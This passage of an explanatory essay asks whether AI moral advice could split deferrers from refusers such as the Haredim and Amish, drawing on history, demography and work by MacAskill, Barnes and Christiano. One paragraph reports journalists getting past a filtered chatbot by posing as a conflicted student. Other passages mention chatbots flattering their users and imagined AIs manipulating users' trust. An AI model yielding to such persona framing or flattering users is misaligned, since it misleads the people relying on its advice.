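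The Gur ruling is the most relevant to moral advice because it in effect refuses AI as an adviser while accepting it as a tool. It forbids any dialogue with AI, even for work, but allows supervised use of tools that only produce something, such as a picture, according to Israel National News. The Karlin-Stolin Hasidim barred teenagers from using AI on their own and let adults use it only for specific, necessary information, Israel National News reported.

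The rabbis' reasons resemble those of secular refusers. The Lakewood leaders told Keene that people who get used to a chatbot's agreement will cope badly with friction at home. They also said that effort is what makes Torah study holy, so using a machine to avoid the effort defeats the purpose of studying. Others feared for their own role. Ynetnews' *NY rabbis sign statement against AI calling it 'abomination'* mentions concern that AI could replace the practice of asking a rabbi questions.

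Binyamin Chuta, an Israeli rabbi who rules on questions of Jewish law, made a subtler objection when interviewed for *The Haredim’s New, Liberal Friend* (Spiriton, 2026). He gives people one answer without mentioning the others, but he expects a chatbot to list every rabbinic opinion and let them pick the easiest. His complaint here is that AI would lead people to defer too little. He also called AI "a rabbi that gives permission for everything", which fits the evidence that chatbots tend to excuse the people who consult them.

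### Whether people obey

Many Haredim evidently use AI, even for questions of Jewish law. In an informal 2025 survey by Ruth Tsuria, a researcher at Seton Hall University, 94% of ultra-Orthodox respondents in the United States used AI at least weekly and two thirds asked it about Jewish law, according to NEWSru.co.il (2026), a Russian-language Israeli news site. The figures are probably too high, since an informal survey is likely to miss the people who avoid technology most. Still, in *Our Alternative To AI*, a Yated Ne'eman columnist writes that he and many fellow rabbis now get questions that begin "ChatGPT says" and end by asking what the rabbi thinks.

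The rabbis also disagree among themselves. Byron (2026), in *The Jewish Case Against AI*, notes that no central body can bind all Haredim and that other Haredi groups mocked the Lakewood meeting. Elsewhere in Orthodox Judaism, a common position is that AI may give information about Jewish law but not rule on what someone should do. An answer on Yeshiva.co makes this distinction, and *ChatGPT and the Shulchan Aruch* (Amar, 2026) describes a rabbi who uses AI almost daily but warns against treating it as a legal authority. On this view, a chatbot could explain to Anna what the sources teach about honouring parents, but a rabbi would decide about the care home.

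Filters have trouble enforcing that line. Spiriton's team tested a chatbot on a strictly filtered public computer in Bnei Brak, a largely Haredi city in Israel, and got around the restrictions within minutes. They posed as a student who felt it was immoral not to join the army, although all his rabbis forbade it. The chatbot gave them an argument for enlisting and contact details for doing so. The test shows what a determined user can obtain, which may differ from what an ordinary user hears. The supposed student had also made his leaning clear, and a chatbot that echoes its users' views might have given the opposite answer to someone who opposed enlistment.

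Spiriton also interviewed Malki, a 21-year-old who had left her Hasidic community about a year earlier and could not imagine having done so without AI. She had asked it about work, large families and how to tell her parents. She was already thinking of leaving when she began asking, so AI may have made it easier for her to leave without making her want to. *Utilizing information communication technologies (ICTs) during the process of disaffiliating* (David and Shomron, 2025) compares leaving such a community to migration, in which people must learn a new culture. If AI helps people with doubts to leave, those who stay will be more alike and perhaps stricter, as among the Amish after 1910.

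Some religious organisations have responded by building their own AI. At the suggestion of people in Chabad, a Hasidic movement that embraces new media, the computer scientist Moshe Koppel developed Rav Dicta, a chatbot that answers from rabbinic literature. NEWSru.co.il reports that Koppel intends it for study, not as a replacement for a rabbi. In September 2026, the organisation Guard Your Eyes advertised, in The Yeshiva World's *Ask It Anything*, an AI hotline for questions about sexual purity. The hotline works from any telephone, and callers have the kind of dialogue with AI that Gur forbids.

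### Other churches set limits

Large Christian churches have mostly told members how to use AI, not to refuse it. In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter to the Church, to AI. He wrote that AI's imitation of advice and friendship can be "at times genuinely helpful" but can mislead less discerning people, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. He also warned that handing decisions to machines may "weaken personal creativity and judgment", according to Religion News Service (2026). Neither passage forbids Catholics from asking a chatbot about a care home.

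A rule from The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints is closer to the subject. In December 2025 the church added guidance to its handbook that leaders should not rely on AI to advise members on medical, financial, legal or other sensitive matters, according to its *Church Handbook Offers Enduring Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. Members remain free to ask AI themselves, and the guidance allows AI for research, editing and translation.

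At a summit in August 2026, four American denominations with more than 12 million members, including the Episcopal Church and the United Methodist Church, discussed what happens to people's faith if AI takes over prayer, study and sermon writing (Deseret News, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence is not just another resource* (Evangelical Focus, 2026) describes a guide that recommends AI for administration but warns churches against making it a spiritual authority.

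Many churchgoers are less wary of AI. In a November 2025 survey cited by Beliefnet, 34% of practising Christians in the United States agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's, compared with 27% of non-Christians. Some of them may have agreed because they have a low opinion of pastors. Still, a church in which a third of members hold this view is unlikely to break away from society over a refusal to use AI.

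### New advisers that caused no schism

Newspaper advice columns offered strangers' moral judgments to millions of people without dividing them. In the 1690s, the London bookseller John Dunton's *Athenian Mercury* answered anonymous readers' questions, many of them about love and conscience. From 1906, the New York Yiddish newspaper *Forward* advised Jewish immigrants on family quarrels and on marrying outside the faith. By the late twentieth century, Ann Landers and "Dear Abby" had tens of millions of American readers. Readers could take advice from both a columnist and a pastor, and the columnists often referred them to a pastor or counsellor.

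Psychotherapy is more like a chatbot. A therapist talks with one person in private, remembers what they said and has no congregation. Some people refused it on moral grounds. The American pastor Jay Adams argued in *Competent to Counsel* (1970) that Christians should take counselling from the Bible rather than secular psychology, and the Church of Scientology still campaigns against psychiatry. But many churches adopted therapy by training their own clergy in counselling. Catholics could see a therapist and remain Catholic, so those who did and those who didn't stayed in the same parishes.

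Values may still have changed. The sociologist Philip Rieff argued in 1966 that a therapeutic outlook, concerned with personal well-being, was displacing older religious codes. If he was right, this outlook also reached people who had never seen a therapist, through films, schools and sermons. Society as a whole changed while the gap between clients and non-clients stayed small, as in the model where refusers have no anchor strong enough to keep their values in place.

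People can ignore a religious authority's ban on a private technology without leaving the religion. In 1968 Pope Paul VI confirmed the Catholic ban on artificial contraception, but large numbers of Catholics in Western countries used it anyway and kept going to Mass. Their priests could not see what they did at home, and few of the couples wanted a new church.

### Why a list of schisms overstates the risk

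Someone who searches history for refusals of new authorities will mostly find the ones that ended in a split, because schisms leave names, buildings and archives, while disputes that fade leave very little.

Suppose that people have seriously refused 100 new moral authorities or technologies since 1500, and that 5 of these refusals led to lasting splits. A list of schisms would contain only those 5, making a split look like the normal result when the real rate was 5%. Such a list can also mislead about causes. If the refusers had their own clergy in all 5 splits, clergy might look decisive. But if refusers also had their own clergy in 60 of the other 95 cases, then only 5 of the 65 cases with separate clergy, or about 8%, ended in a split, so separate clergy would be a poor predictor of a split even if it were necessary for one.

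Nobody knows how often refusals end in a split, because nobody has a complete list of the ones that didn't. The cases in the table are not a representative sample, so the share of them that ended in a split can't be used to estimate the odds of a split over AI.

| Case | Who refused, and why | Wider divergence in values | What kept the sides apart | Time to a split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reformers' use of the Bible, spread by print | Catholics, who relied on the Church to interpret it | Yes: divorce, monasteries, married clergy | Rulers, clergy, schools | 38 years to legal recognition |
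| Russian ritual reforms | Old Believers, who saw the old rite as the true faith | Yes: marriage, dress, contact with outsiders | Persecution, taxes, loss of shared clergy | About 14 years |
| Papal infallibility | Old Catholics, who thought the doctrine new | Yes: celibacy, lay government, later women priests | Own bishops and synods | About 3 years |
| Telephone, Lancaster Amish | The majority, to protect community life | Little | Shunning, separate congregations | About 30 years after the first local lines |
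| Telephone, Lancaster Mennonites | Some members, for similar reasons | No | Nothing, because they compromised | No split |
| Internet and AI, Haredim | Rabbis, who feared heresy and lost authority | Already present | Schools, marriage, rabbinical rulings | No new split so far |
| Psychotherapy | Some pastors and Scientologists | Perhaps, but across society | Very little | No general split |
| Advice columns | Hardly anyone | No | Nothing | No split |
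| Contraception, Catholics | The pope, on moral grounds | Between members and official teaching | Nothing | No general split |

In every split in the table, the refusers or their opponents had an organisation that could expel people or set up a rival to the old one. In the cases without a split, people could usually use the new thing and keep their old membership. This is only a tendency, since the two Mennonite churches were much alike and the telephone divided one but not the other.

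### Where AI differs

A church will find it hard to expel members for asking a chatbot, because doing so leaves no visible sign. In earlier cases, an Amish bishop could follow a telephone wire to a house, and Old Believers showed their allegiance by how they crossed themselves. The Satmar leader's order to report other people fits this problem, because enforcing a ban on something others can't see depends on informers.

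Chatbots also answer each person separately, and only Anna sees the answer she gets. Luther's pamphlets gave every reader the same words, so supporters in different cities could rally around them and opponents could print a reply. If chatbots nudged millions of people towards a more secular view of family duties, the deferrers would have no shared text to rally around and might not notice that they had moved together. Refusers would have nothing definite to argue against. Such a split would be slower to form, less hostile and harder to notice than the Reformation.

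People who use AI in secret can stay in communities that officially refuse it. Clergy do this to some extent. One minister told WYSU (2025), an American public radio station, that her colleagues speak of AI in hushed tones, and that ChatGPT had written her a very good 900-word sermon in under 30 seconds, which felt wrong. Secret use weakens a split, as second-hand advice does, but it also makes the refusing community look more united than it is. Leaders who discover it may respond with stricter separation, which would reduce contact between the groups and strengthen the split.

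Finally, ChatGPT has no congregation of users who meet or raise children together because of it. *AI Chatbots Enter Churches, Raising New Faith Questions*, from World Religion News, mentions a possible exception, a belief system that AI agents reportedly created in early 2026 on a social network for agents only, but its adherents were software. Religious chatbots such as LOGOS, which Eurasia Review describes as grounded in Orthodox Church teaching, direct people back to an existing church.

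A split can happen even if the deferrers never organise. The Old Order Amish have kept themselves apart from a surrounding society that never organised itself around the telephone. But the refusers do need an organisation, and most people who refuse AI have none. A writer in the Jewish Journal argues that a community with a shared code can choose which technologies to accept, while an individual is "a sitting duck for market forces". The designer with a "not by AI" badge has no separate school for the children and no rule about whom they may marry. Ben does have a church, but if it is like most churches that have ruled on AI, it will let its other members ask a chatbot for advice.

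## Judging whether a split would last

To last, a split would have to continue after Anna and Ben die. If Ben's daughter starts asking a chatbot moral questions, the gap between his values and Anna's could end when he dies.

Several writers on the long-term effects of AI think future technology could make such a split permanent. Their arguments are mostly about AI much more capable than today's, so there is little direct evidence for or against them. Population records of the Amish and the Haredim are stronger evidence on whether a split can last, but both groups were separate long before chatbots existed.

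The usual term for a permanent outcome is lock-in. William MacAskill borrows a definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. By this definition, a feature of society becomes locked in when uncertainty about its long-run outcome falls sharply. If it became nearly certain in 2060 that Anna's and Ben's descendants would never share a morality again, the split would be locked in from 2060, even if both moralities kept changing. People might also have the power to undo the split but never choose to.

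### Persuasive AI and protective parents

Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) starts by observing that ideologies already compete. The ideologies that grow tend to be those whose followers recruit other people and keep their own children as believers. But beliefs pass imperfectly from parents to children, and false ideas lose some followers when experience contradicts them. An AI that argued for an ideology patiently and personally for years could weaken both limits.

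Parents would then have good reason to fear other people's AIs. They might allow their children only material that fits the family's views, and parents would be stricter as rival AIs became more persuasive. At the extreme, Barnes thinks society could break up into "isolated ideological clades" (a clade is a branch of the evolutionary tree) that cooperate badly and no longer think about morality together. The other extreme she mentions is stable authoritarian rule.

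Most of the people in this story use AI, but different families rely on rival AI tutors, so the deferrers split among themselves. The argument also gives refusers a stronger motive to avoid AI, since keeping it away from a child altogether is the simplest protection.

Barnes estimated the chance that three kinds of persuasive AI would become possible:

| Kind of AI | Effect on about half the people who use it | Her estimate |
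|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | They trust it above other sources for days, despite a warning that it may lie | 15% |
| Companion | After some months, it sways them as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | They prefer its advice to their friends' on questions they can't check, and let it filter their news | 30% |

Barnes's figures, which she calls "very made-up", are the chances that the technology would be feasible, with about $100 million of effort, at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans. Once AI can make such plans, she expects systems that seek power for themselves to be the bigger problem. The chance of isolated clades must be lower than any of these figures, because people would also have to build the technology, use it widely and fail to protect themselves.

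She has other doubts too. Evolution should have made people hard to manipulate, since anyone strangers could easily talk into things would have done badly. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. She thinks past alarms about declining public reasoning have mostly been wrong. Overall, she rates the threat as perhaps a tenth the size of the standard worry about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. In her three scenarios for the following ten years, ideological groups become almost completely isolated only in the pessimistic one. In the middle scenario, people are more polarized and segregated, but most schools in rich countries are slow to adopt AI tutors.

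Barnes wrote this before ChatGPT existed, and something like the assistant she described now partly exists. The Opinium poll implies that about 11% of British adults use chatbots for personal guidance and find them more helpful than family and friends. The persuasion experiments fit her account less well, because much of the effect had faded after a month. But Barnes anticipated this. An AI can keep influencing someone without permanently changing their mind if the person trusts it and comes back before the effect wears off.

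Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting, wrote a speculative story set in 2028 about how rival AIs might divide people. Trump's supporters use an AI called DR-MAGA, the far left uses DR-JUSTICE, and people in the middle often use DR-INTELLECT. The most accurate AI, DR-BAYSIAN, is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, and DR-MAGA has become very good at making its users distrust DR-BAYSIAN. People give their AIs money to bet against each other. DR-BAYSIAN wins at first, but its lead shrinks over time. Short-term decisions improve, while the less accurate AIs get better at keeping their users loyal. The AIs then race to win over the remaining undecided people, who are much cheaper to convert than committed ones. In the end, nearly everyone with money or power is locked in to one AI, and the AIs trade with each other on their users' behalf.

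In a world like Gooen's, moral advice would get the least correction, because bets can correct an AI that predicts elections badly but can't settle whether Anna should have chosen the care home. But today's leading models have nearly identical value profiles. Camps like these would require companies to deliberately build models with different values, and many people to choose one and stay with it.

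### Whether longer reflection would bring agreement

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, argues against expecting people to eventually work out the right moral answers, with or without AI, and end up agreeing. The paper examines whether most people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it.

They first address how much people already agree. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any goal. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter will both want to cure diseases. Once the diseases are gone and technology can produce either kind of life on demand, the two will want very different things.

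People may also agree now because they have done little thinking so far. Similarly, two people who leave the same spot in directions 5 degrees apart are less than a metre apart after walking 10 metres, but about 14 kilometres apart after walking 160 kilometres.

Moral reflection probably doesn't go in a straight line. In their essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat it as partly random and model it as a random walk in two dimensions, in which the expected distance between two walkers grows with the square root of time. If each takes one-metre steps in random directions, they are typically about 4.5 metres apart after 10 steps and 570 metres apart after each has walked 100 miles. They still separate, but far more slowly than if they walked in straight lines. A reader commenting on a summary, MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025),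 objected that nothing justified the choice of two dimensions. Moorhouse agreed that it was arbitrary, but both thought the walkers would also drift apart in more dimensions.

Either way, the result holds only if nothing pulls them together. Suppose the random walkers also move 1% of the way back towards a common point at every step. The typical distance between them then levels off at about 10 metres, however long they walk. So even a weak pull can limit how far apart they get, provided that it never stops and acts on everyone. Moral truth might supply such a pull, if it exists and people can find it.

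Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that it would be enough. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. They expect that if realism is correct, the moral truth would strike most people as strange, even alien. On one version of realism, believing that something is wrong automatically gives a person some motivation to avoid doing it. People might then prefer not to find out, as some avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. On another version, people can believe that something is wrong without being motivated to avoid it, so everyone might learn the truth and carry on as before.

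If realism is false, there is no moral truth for people to converge on, so agreement has to come from similar starting points and similar ways of reflecting. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this leaves too many "free parameters", or choices that nothing settles. Even two people who agree that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on which experiences are best, including kinds that nobody has had yet. When reflecting, people would also have to choose how much weight to give their first intuitions, which arguments to find persuasive, and how far to move from their present views.

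Very capable AI could help correct the errors of fact and logic behind some moral disagreements. Anna and Ben might disagree less if both knew how people like their mothers fare in care homes. But people may choose AI advisers trained in different ways, much as politicians pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out. Others may limit their reflection so that it can never lead them out of their religion. Many won't want to reflect at all. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would find the idea of endless reflection senseless, or would see the person they might become after it as a stranger whose advice they needn't follow.

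The argument is persuasive against complete agreement, but avoiding a split requires much less agreement than that. The argument concerns whether humanity would hit a very narrow target. People could miss it by a wide margin and still live in one society with a broad spread of opinion, as they do now. Nothing in the argument implies that they would form two camps, or that one camp would consist of people who refuse AI.

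The same reader suggested another reason people might come to agree. Most people go along with whatever morality polite society requires, but a few actively look for better answers, and over many generations they could change everyone else's views. Moorhouse replied that this works only if better views are also more persuasive, and bad ones may spread more easily. One participant in *Dialogue*, an online discussion with the AI researcher known as Davidad, is more hopeful, arguing that recent AI models seem to have grasped what goodness is instead of merely mirroring human values. If so, people who consult different models should get similar advice. The models' similar value profiles are consistent with this, but companies train them on much the same text in much the same ways, which would make them similar even if they hadn't grasped what goodness is.

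### Deliberating apart

Paul Christiano's proposal for protecting moral thinking from the pressures of an AI race could involve groups separating on purpose. He distinguishes deliberation (working out what one wants, learning and settling disagreements) from competition (such as making money, running campaigns and fighting wars). Competition changes people because those who want to win have to adopt whatever beliefs and habits help them win. He expects AI to make this worse by speeding up competition.

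Christiano prefers to "decouple" competing from thinking about how to live. If AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted, Anna's and Ben's descendants could each have an AI that earned money and kept them safe. Meanwhile they could take as long as they liked to decide how to live, and then tell their AIs what to do with the resources. The alternative is to stop competing until everyone has finished thinking, but that would mean halting even economic growth that might give someone an advantage.

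Persuasion complicates this neat division. People need to talk to each other to learn and to settle disagreements, but every conversation is also a chance to manipulate someone. Christiano admits he has no clean solution. One possibility is that the two groups separate, deliberate on their own, perhaps for a very long time, and meet again when they are ready. Reuniting might then be hard, because either group could have turned hostile and the other could not easily tell. He suggests that they might share detailed records of their history or join new communities whose origins both sides trust, though he calls these remedies exotic.

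A split could happen this way without anyone being a fanatic, unlike in the route Barnes describes. Both groups could be acting sensibly, given a real risk of manipulation, but separating would still cut off the contact that might otherwise resolve their moral differences.

Christiano also sees a danger in his own proposal. A community with bad habits of reasoning normally loses money and influence to communities that see the world more accurately. If AI systems did all the competing, such a community could keep its share of the world's resources however strange its beliefs became, and the only remedy would be for its members to "snap out of it".

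Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about these problems for years, thinks good habits of reasoning could decay without pressure from conquest or competition. They spread from the European Enlightenment largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to keep up. People hold many beliefs partly to show which group they belong to, so beliefs can drift as fashions do. Dai saw signs of decay on both sides of American politics, including friends who could not be talked out of the claim that Trump had won the 2020 election.

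Christiano replied that he saw little evidence of permanent backsliding, and that violence or insecure property seemed to play a part in many of the bad cases. The two then put numbers on the share of the future's potential value that people would lose by deliberating badly:

| | Estimated loss | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Dai | "easily >50%" | People may never recover from bad ideas, or may ask their AIs to fix those ideas in place |
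| Christiano | About 20% | 10% from mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and 10% from harder ones |

Dai took Christiano's figure to mean that almost everyone would eventually recover from bad ideas, and asked what would cause that recovery. Christiano worried mainly about the ability to lock in a poor view before anyone could reconsider, which he thought accounted for most of the first 10%. He favoured restricting some kinds of binding commitment that AI would make possible.

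Both numbers are guesses, and neither is the probability of a split. Dai has remained worried. A later post, *Wei Dai's Shortform*, suggests that defending people against AI persuasion may require understanding what makes a philosophical argument correct, which could take decades. Dai has also expressed pessimism about the future's expected value but declined to put a figure on it.

Some historical evidence supports each side. Old Believers still exist more than 350 years after the reforms they rejected, so competition with a far larger society doesn't always eliminate a minority's beliefs. But many of their descendants did leave, and most Catholics who doubted papal infallibility stayed in the Church. People often change their beliefs, or at least which group they belong to, when they can leave and the other group will accept them.

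### What pulls groups back together

Social pressure is one of the better documented forces that can close a moral divide. Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church until the US government set out to end it, jailing polygamists and seizing church property. In 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation that the practice should stop, and today most Mormons disapprove of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill use this case, along with the spread of democracy to Germany and Japan after the Second World War, to show that agreement can come from pressure rather than insight. For a split between communities, the cause of agreement matters less than the result. Mormons first conformed outwardly, and later generations came to believe in the new rule, though small breakaway groups still practise polygamy.

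Law has had less effect on the Haredim than it had on the Mormons. *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025) reports that 3,060 Haredim entered military or civilian service in the latest year, hardly more than the 3,022 in 2015, although the Haredi population had grown by half. Most recruits whom the army counts as Haredi no longer consider themselves Haredi. Political strength is one likely reason for the difference. The two main Haredi parties won 14.1% of the vote in 2022, while the Mormons of 1890 had no comparable power in Washington.

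Trade and work also reduce separation, since a group that sells to outsiders or works for them has to use some of their tools. The share of Israeli Haredim who use the internet rose from 28% in 2008 to 69%, and Cahaner and Malach also found more vocational training and some movement into high-tech jobs. Haredi women are now almost as likely to work as other Jewish women. But the share of Haredi men with jobs rose only from 52% to 54% in a decade, and the number of men in full-time religious study grew by 83% between 2013 and 2023, probably because the state increased its support for them.

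So outside money can weaken the pressure to adopt neighbours' habits for work. If AI systems earned everyone's income, as in Christiano's proposal, no group would need to learn those habits to make a living. Groups might still trade, but their AIs could handle it without the people ever meeting.

Marriage mixes families directly. Barnes cites surveys from 2016 in which about 25% of people in Britain and 40% in the United States said they would be unhappy if their child married someone from the opposing political party. The British share had risen considerably since 2008, but she notes that marriages across party lines may not have become rarer. Nobody seems to have asked parents how they would feel about their child marrying someone who takes moral advice from a chatbot. Strict religious groups can rely on rules about marriage, but most people who refuse AI have no such rule and will probably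 marry someone who uses it.

### Birth rates and retention

People also leave strict groups, and whether the group survives depends on how many children it has to lose. If everyone marries and nobody joins from outside, the next generation's size is roughly:

size now × (children per couple ÷ 2) × share of children who stay

Amish families have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of those children join the church as young adults, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026). At those rates, 100 Amish adults would have about 213 successors. The table applies the same formula to other cases, assuming 85% retention in each.

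| Group | Children per couple | Successors per 100 adults | Retention needed to avoid shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amish | 5 | 213 | 40% |
| Haredim in Israel, 2021–2023 | 6.5 | 276 | 31% |
| Haredim, if births fall as projected | 4.3 | 183 | 47% |
| A group with two children per couple | 2 | 85 | 100% |
| A group with about the US average | 1.6 | 68 | Impossible without converts |

The last two rows probably describe most people who refuse AI. A designer who objects to the use of artists' work may pass that objection on to their children, but a group with ordinary birth rates shrinks unless it keeps winning converts. The Amish would still grow slightly if their retention rate fell by half. If AI helped many more young people leave, as the Hasidic woman Malki said it had helped her, groups like the Amish would grow more slowly but would not necessarily disappear.

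A small group can grow quickly and still take more than a century to become a large share of a country's population. Elizabethtown College estimates that there were 421,200 Amish in North America in June 2026, 32% more than in 2017, and that their population doubles about every 20 years. The increase since 2017 implies a doubling time of about 22 years, and last year's increase alone implies about 28. At these two slower rates, the Amish would need roughly 140 to 180 years to reach 34 million people, a tenth of today's US population.

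The Haredim are much closer to that point. Cahaner and Malach report that they number about 1.45 million, or 14.3% of Israelis, and are growing by about 4.2% a year. Under the official projection, they will make up 24.4% of the population by 2050, while the Israel Democracy Institute expects about 22%.

Such forecasts depend on birth rates that are already falling. Haredi women had 7.5 children on average in 2003–2005 and 6.5 in 2021–2023, and the Taub Center's *Demography chapter, State of the Nation Report 2025* (2025) projects a decline to 4.3. Even the present size of the group is uncertain. Ynetnews' *One in eight Israelis is Haredi; decline in birth rates continues* gives another institute's count of 1.26 million in late 2024, with 6.1 children per woman. The gap of nearly 200,000 people between the counts is probably due in large part to different ways of deciding who is Haredi.

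Refusing technology may itself help a group grow. The American Spectator's *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000* describes a study of people who speak Pennsylvania Dutch, the language of most Amish. Those who lived on farms without phones showed no sign of limiting births, even after age 35, while the speakers as a whole showed modest signs of it. But the strictest families may simply be more likely both to reject phones and to want many children. The share of Amish children who stay Amish has also risen over the past century, while the surrounding society became steadily more different from theirs.

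But a community can grow without refusal becoming more common. The Haredi population grew by half in the same decade that its internet use rose from 42% to 69%. It kept its own school system, which now teaches 27% of pupils in Hebrew-language education. A Haredi community whose members all used a rabbinically approved chatbot could remain just as separate as one that banned AI. Whether a group teaches its own children is therefore a more useful guide to whether a split will last than whether its members own phones.

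### Decades or much longer

The forces in these arguments work on very different timescales.

| Force | Effect | When it could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Separate schools, marriage rules | Keep groups apart | Already at work |
| Birth rates and retention | Keep refusing groups alive and growing | One generation to double, often a century or more to become a large share |
| Law, trade, pressure to conform | Pull groups together | Years to decades |
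| Intermarriage and leaving | Pull groups together | One or two generations |
| Rival AIs with loyal users | Divide deferrers among themselves | Possible within decades with AI not far beyond today's |
| Very long moral reflection | Could carry groups far apart | Centuries at human speed, less with far more capable AI |
| AI that enforces a group's rules, children with chosen values, people who fix their own beliefs | Make a split nearly permanent | Needs far more capable AI |

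The last row comes from MacAskill, who argues that values have always changed partly because people die and can't choose what their successors will believe. Future technology could remove both limits. Parents might choose their children's values, believers might alter their brains so that no evidence could shake their faith, and rulers might live indefinitely. A government or community could give an AI its constitution to enforce, and keep copies of the original AI to check that later versions had not drifted. MacAskill adds that technology might make territory much easier to defend than to attack, so no group could conquer another and impose its values.

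"Far more capable AI" may be only decades away. In August 2025 MacAskill cited a forecast from the site Metaculus that gave a 77% chance of human-level AI by 2045. If that is about right, the slow forces and the powerful ones could act at the same time. A group that kept its children as members for one more generation might then have the means to keep them permanently. MacAskill calls this process "lock-in escape velocity", in which rulers who are secure in power for 10 years use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40.

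A reader of MacAskill's *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025) pointed out that this assumes the rulers' motives stay the same while their power grows. Leaders sometimes change course, as the Haredi rabbis did when they first demanded a total ban on the internet and later settled for filters.

The technologies that could make a community's values permanent all depend on advanced AI, so they would mainly be available to people who accept it. A group like the Gur Hasidim, who reject AI as an adviser but allow some uses of it as a tool, might use it to enforce their rules. Stricter refusers would have to depend on large families, their own schools and the tolerance of much more powerful neighbours.

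## Deciding whether divergence is bad and what to do about it

A split could last for centuries without doing much harm. The Amish and their neighbours, for example, disagree about a great deal but mostly live in peace. To judge a split, we need to ask whether individuals should defer to AI on moral questions and, separately, whether a society is worse off when its groups come to hold different values.

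Whether deference is good for an individual, whether it is good for society, and whether divergence is bad can have different answers. Suppose AI advice slightly improved every deferrer's decisions. Each would have a good reason to defer, but if they all relied on one model, a single flaw in it would mislead millions of people at once. Deference could also weaken a person's judgment even in a society with no moral divergence.

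### The case for artificial moral advisers

People often fail to live up to their own principles. In 2015 Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed software that would help. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) developed the idea. It describes a shopper who wants free-range eggs but has no time to investigate and chooses by the picture on the box. An artificial moral adviser would take the shopper's values as input, gather the facts and recommend the option that best fits those values. If users had no clear principles, it would ask them about a series of cases and work out rules from their answers.

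Anna might tell such an adviser that her mother's wishes matter more to her than her own career, but less than her mother's safety. The adviser could then look up how often people with her mother's condition fall at home and what inspectors found at the local care homes, and tell her which option is best if those are her principles. Giubilini and Savulescu think this would respect Anna's autonomy, and that surprising advice could make people reconsider their principles. For example, a utilitarian who is advised to give away half their income might conclude that they are not a utilitarian.

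Advice of this kind shouldn't pull the people who defer to it in the same direction, because each user supplies their own values. But Giubilini and Savulescu also want built-in "moral filters", designed with help from a pool of experts, to stop the adviser from recommending things like killing or stealing. They reject moral relativism and hope the adviser will eventually lead people towards more objective moral codes, perhaps even as a "persuader". An adviser that started out neutral could therefore come, by design, to push its users in the same direction.

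### Objections to moral deference

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines Google Morals, an app that answers moral questions the way Google Maps gives directions. Relying on it seems wrong in a way that relying on Google Maps does not, even to someone who believes in objective moral truths and thinks the app reports them accurately. Howell distinguishes several kinds of deference, which the table applies to Anna.

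| Kind of deference | What Anna takes on trust | How troubling Howell finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | How people like her mother fare in care homes | Apparently not at all |
| Derivative | How the values she has stated balance out in this case | Somewhat |
| Derivative, with ignorance | A verdict based on her values, though she doesn't know which ones or how | More |
| Foundational | A value she didn't hold before, such as that her career matters as much as her mother's wishes | Most |

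Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser would mostly involve the first two kinds. An ordinary chatbot's answer could involve any of them, because Anna can't easily tell whose values it rests on.

One explanation for the unease about moral deference is that nobody can check whether a moral adviser is reliable. Howell doubts that this fully explains it, since people rightly trust scientists whose record they can't check. The unease also remains when people defer to their own past beliefs. If someone with amnesia learns what they used to think their wife's name was, they should believe it. But if they learn that they used to think abortion was wrong, it seems odd to adopt that belief for this reason alone.

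Other explanations concern how deference affects the person who defers. According to the philosopher Alison Hills, that person lacks moral understanding, the ability to explain why something is right and to apply the reasons to new cases. Anna might know from a reliable chatbot that the care home is the right choice, yet not know what to do when her mother, now living there, refuses her medicines.

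Howell's own explanation is about virtue. A kind person notices that someone needs help, feels moved and acts. A belief that Anna has accepted on an app's word may have no connection to her feelings and habits. Needing to defer can therefore be a sign of a gap in someone's character, and deferring can also create such a gap.

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, warned of moral deskilling in 2015, comparing it to the way craftspeople lost skills when machines took over their work. She also thought technology could improve moral skills. Researchers could test for deskilling by asking long-term users of AI advice to judge unfamiliar cases without it, then comparing their explanations with those they gave before they started using it.

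Defenders of deference reply that independence can harm other people. David Enoch argues that refusing to defer to someone who judges a moral question more reliably increases the risk of wronging somebody. Gopal Sreenivasan also defends deference in *A plea for moral deference*, where he notes that critics have called the practice "unacceptable" and "off-putting". Howell's complaint is about the person who needs to defer, not the act itself. Even he thinks that people should usually defer when learning the answer for themselves would be a substantial burden.

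The objections are therefore strongest against habitual deference. Anna will decide about a care home once or twice in her life, and a mistake would harm her mother. Someone who asks a chatbot every day how to treat their friends is giving up far more practice to avoid much smaller mistakes.

Enoch's argument also applies only if the adviser is more reliable than the user. Howell suggests that people test an adviser on questions they can judge themselves before trusting it on others. This works badly for chatbots, because one that flatters its users will pass by agreeing with them, and a new release can make old results irrelevant.

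People may be less credulous than the critics fear. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, nobody with a robot adviser reported following it blindly, and several people said they did not trust it on moral questions. These self-reports offer limited reassurance, however, because participants in the persuasion experiments misjudged how much advice had affected them.

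### Decisions that advice cannot settle

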